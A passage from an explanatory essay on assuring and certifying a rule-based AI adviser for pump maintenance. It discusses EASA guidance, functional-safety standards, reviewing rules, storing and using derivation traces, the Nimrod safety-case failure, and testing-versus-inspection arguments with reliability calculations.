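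Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA plans to extend it later to knowledge-based and hybrid systems. An adviser built from engineers' rules therefore falls outside this first version. In a separate document, EASA lists explainability among "novel concepts developed for data-driven AI". This may be because certifiers already know how to review written software line by line but can't review a trained network that way.

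In a 2026 paper on its general approach, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also wrote that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover. Providing that role takes more than displaying a trace.

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as automatic shutdown systems. They are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions on four levels by how reliable they must be. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels.

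Two later documents deal with AI more fully. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sets no requirements. It separates AI technology that existing safety standards can cover from technology that needs additional methods or has no adequate methods yet. R0 to R4 would probably be in the first group. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles from the same year, calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI in a vehicle is acceptably safe. A derivation could be part of that evidence, but an argument about a whole system also needs test results and a hazard analysis.

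### Assuring a knowledge-based adviser

The work starts with approving the rules. An engineer who did not write R1 compares it with the pump maker's manual and could catch a wrong limit or a reversed condition. The approver should also examine the rules together, because a set of correct rules can still have a gap. For example, R1 requires both high temperature and high vibration. If a bearing reaches 120 °C but vibrates at only 5 mm/s, the software recommends nothing, even though an engineer would want someone to check the pump. A program can list combinations that no rule covers, but only for quantities the rules already mention.

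Next, the developers have to qualify the reasoner by producing evidence that it applies rules correctly. One method is to have a small, separate program check every derivation. This would catch the bug that recommended P-103, a standby pump for the wrong heat exchanger, but it would miss an absent recommendation, which has no derivation to check. Developers also need test cases with known answers, including cases where the software should issue a warning. These warning cases are especially important because R0 will mark P-102 as available if the reasoner fails to conclude that the pump has a fault.

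Software that engineers use only during design, for example to decide which tests a component needs, counts as a tool. For tools, the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, bases the amount of evidence on whether a malfunction could introduce or conceal an error, and on how likely somebody is to notice it. A reasoner that wrongly skips a stress test deserves strict treatment because the omission may go unnoticed.

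The whole system then needs testing with its sensors, screens and operators. This can catch a temperature sent in Fahrenheit, a language model that turns "no recorded fault" into "ready to run", or a warning that operators overlook. The site could first run the software for several months without showing operators its advice, then compare the advice with what happened. This trial may also reveal an omission such as the oil tank, but only if the contaminated oil causes trouble during those months.

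Once in use, the software should store each derivation with the readings and the versions of the rules and the reasoner. Engineers can use this log to find repeated wrong recommendations, though not to prevent the first. For example, they might find a group of false alarms that all depend on one drifting sensor.

Engineers have to review the software after any change to the plant or the rules. Rerunning all the test cases is safer than rerunning only those whose traces contain the changed rule. For example, if engineers lower the limit in R1 from 90 °C to 85 °C, a pump at 87 °C may now trigger a recommendation, even though R1 never appeared in its earlier trace. A review can also catch outdated rules if maintenance staff report changes to the plant.

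### Traces in accident investigation

After an accident, stored traces let an investigator test possible causes. The investigator can load the rules and readings from that night, change one entry and run the reasoner again. If replacing the temperature reading with the true value leaves the recommendation unchanged, the faulty sensor did not determine the advice. If adding the shared tank and the exception for contaminated supplies removes the recommendation, their omission affected it. These tests cannot establish whether different advice would have prevented the accident, because the operators might have switched pumps anyway.

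The investigator can also search past logs for other recommendations that relied on the same entry. If, for example, R0 had treated an uninspected pump as available on 14 earlier occasions at four sites, engineers could inspect those pumps before another one fails. Preventing a second accident in this way may be the most valuable use of stored traces.

This work depends on having the original rules and software. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering the system during their own investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 19 requires them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for a bearing that wears out over a year.

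Different readers will want different explanations from the same record. *Towards Continuous Explainability of Complex AI Systems* (Mueller, Recker and colleagues, 2025) studies AI tools for managing vehicle requirements and distinguishes the needs of three groups. Requirements engineers need explanations in the context of their own work, approval testers need justifications in a set format, and lawyers need explanations they can use in court. A site that stores only a short summary for operators may be unable to produce these later.

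### The Nimrod safety case

A record that looks thorough can also mislead the people who approve a system. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

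BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. They examined the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but judged a fire there improbable. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

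The Nimrod disaster is a single case, so it cannot show how often safety cases are wrong, and it involved no reasoner. Its lesson for traces is limited to how documents affect confidence. The aircraft's file contained hazards, ratings and approvals, and people took comfort from it without checking how much work remained. A certifier could make the same mistake with a pump derivation in which every entry has a source and a signature. The documents did later help Haddon-Cave establish what the teams had missed.

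Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly made, and that a written argument at least gives a reviewer something specific to dispute. The Haddon-Cave review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors, but it did not propose abolishing them.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has criticised safety cases, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She argued that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby, who support structured safety arguments, also want assessors to search for doubts and record how they resolved each one.

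A site can measure how well its reviewers find errors and omissions in the knowledge base. Suppose a manager secretly plants 20 false entries in a copy and deletes ten true ones. The reviewers find 16 of the planted entries (80%) and eight genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the copy contained about 8/0.8 = 10, so about two remain. But if the reviewers notice only two of the ten deletions, the certifier should not treat their approval as evidence that nothing is missing.

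### Approval by testing or by inspection

Some people would go further and approve a well-tested system that gives no reasons at all. The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, because there was good evidence that it worked. By contrast, doctors have often recommended treatments because the mechanism seemed plausible, and those treatments later failed in trials.

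For the pumps, suppose a learned model is wrong in 20 of 10,000 recommendations and the rule-based software in 100. If the certifier rejects the model because its recommendations can't be explained, the site gets 80 more wrong recommendations. The traces would have to help operators catch more than 80 of the software's 100 errors to leave fewer than 20 uncaught, without leading them to reject more correct advice. In most of the experiments on reliance, people rejected about half of the wrong advice or less. If the test results are sound and the errors are equally harmful, the case for the learned model is strong.

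The main difficulty is getting sound test results for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 recommendations, testers need about 3,000 representative cases without an error. For catastrophic failures, the target in civil aviation is less than about one per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

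Those who require inspectable reasons argue that engineers who know the mechanism can judge cases they have not tested. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) argues that learned models in science and engineering see few extreme events in training, and that predicting behaviour under new conditions requires understanding the underlying mechanism. An engineer can tell from R1 in advance that a site with plain bearings should not use the rule, whereas a site using an unexplained model might find this out only when the advice goes wrong.

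This argument works only if the mechanism shown is the one that produced the recommendation. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. A derivation from rules has an advantage because it can show the actual steps.

Vehicle approval already combines the two approaches. According to Mueller and colleagues, testers check vehicles against set limits in standardised tests, and when a vehicle fails, they commonly examine the requirements to find out why. A certifier could treat the pump software in the same way, using tests to decide whether it performs well enough and traces to help engineers understand the failures. For failures too rare to appear in the tests, the certifier would still have to rely on inspection, which is poor at revealing omissions.

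The certifier can reduce that problem by requiring separate protection. Suppose the site is allowed to lose cooling through bad advice at most once in 10,000 recommendations. Testing the software alone to that standard would take about 30,000 cases without an error. If the site adds an automatic trip that shuts down the heat source when flow through E-4 falls, and the trip fails once in 100 times, the software can be wrong once in 100 recommendations, and about 300 cases without an error would be enough. The calculation assumes that the trip fails independently of the software and the pumps, so somebody has to check that it doesn't share a sensor or a power supply with them.
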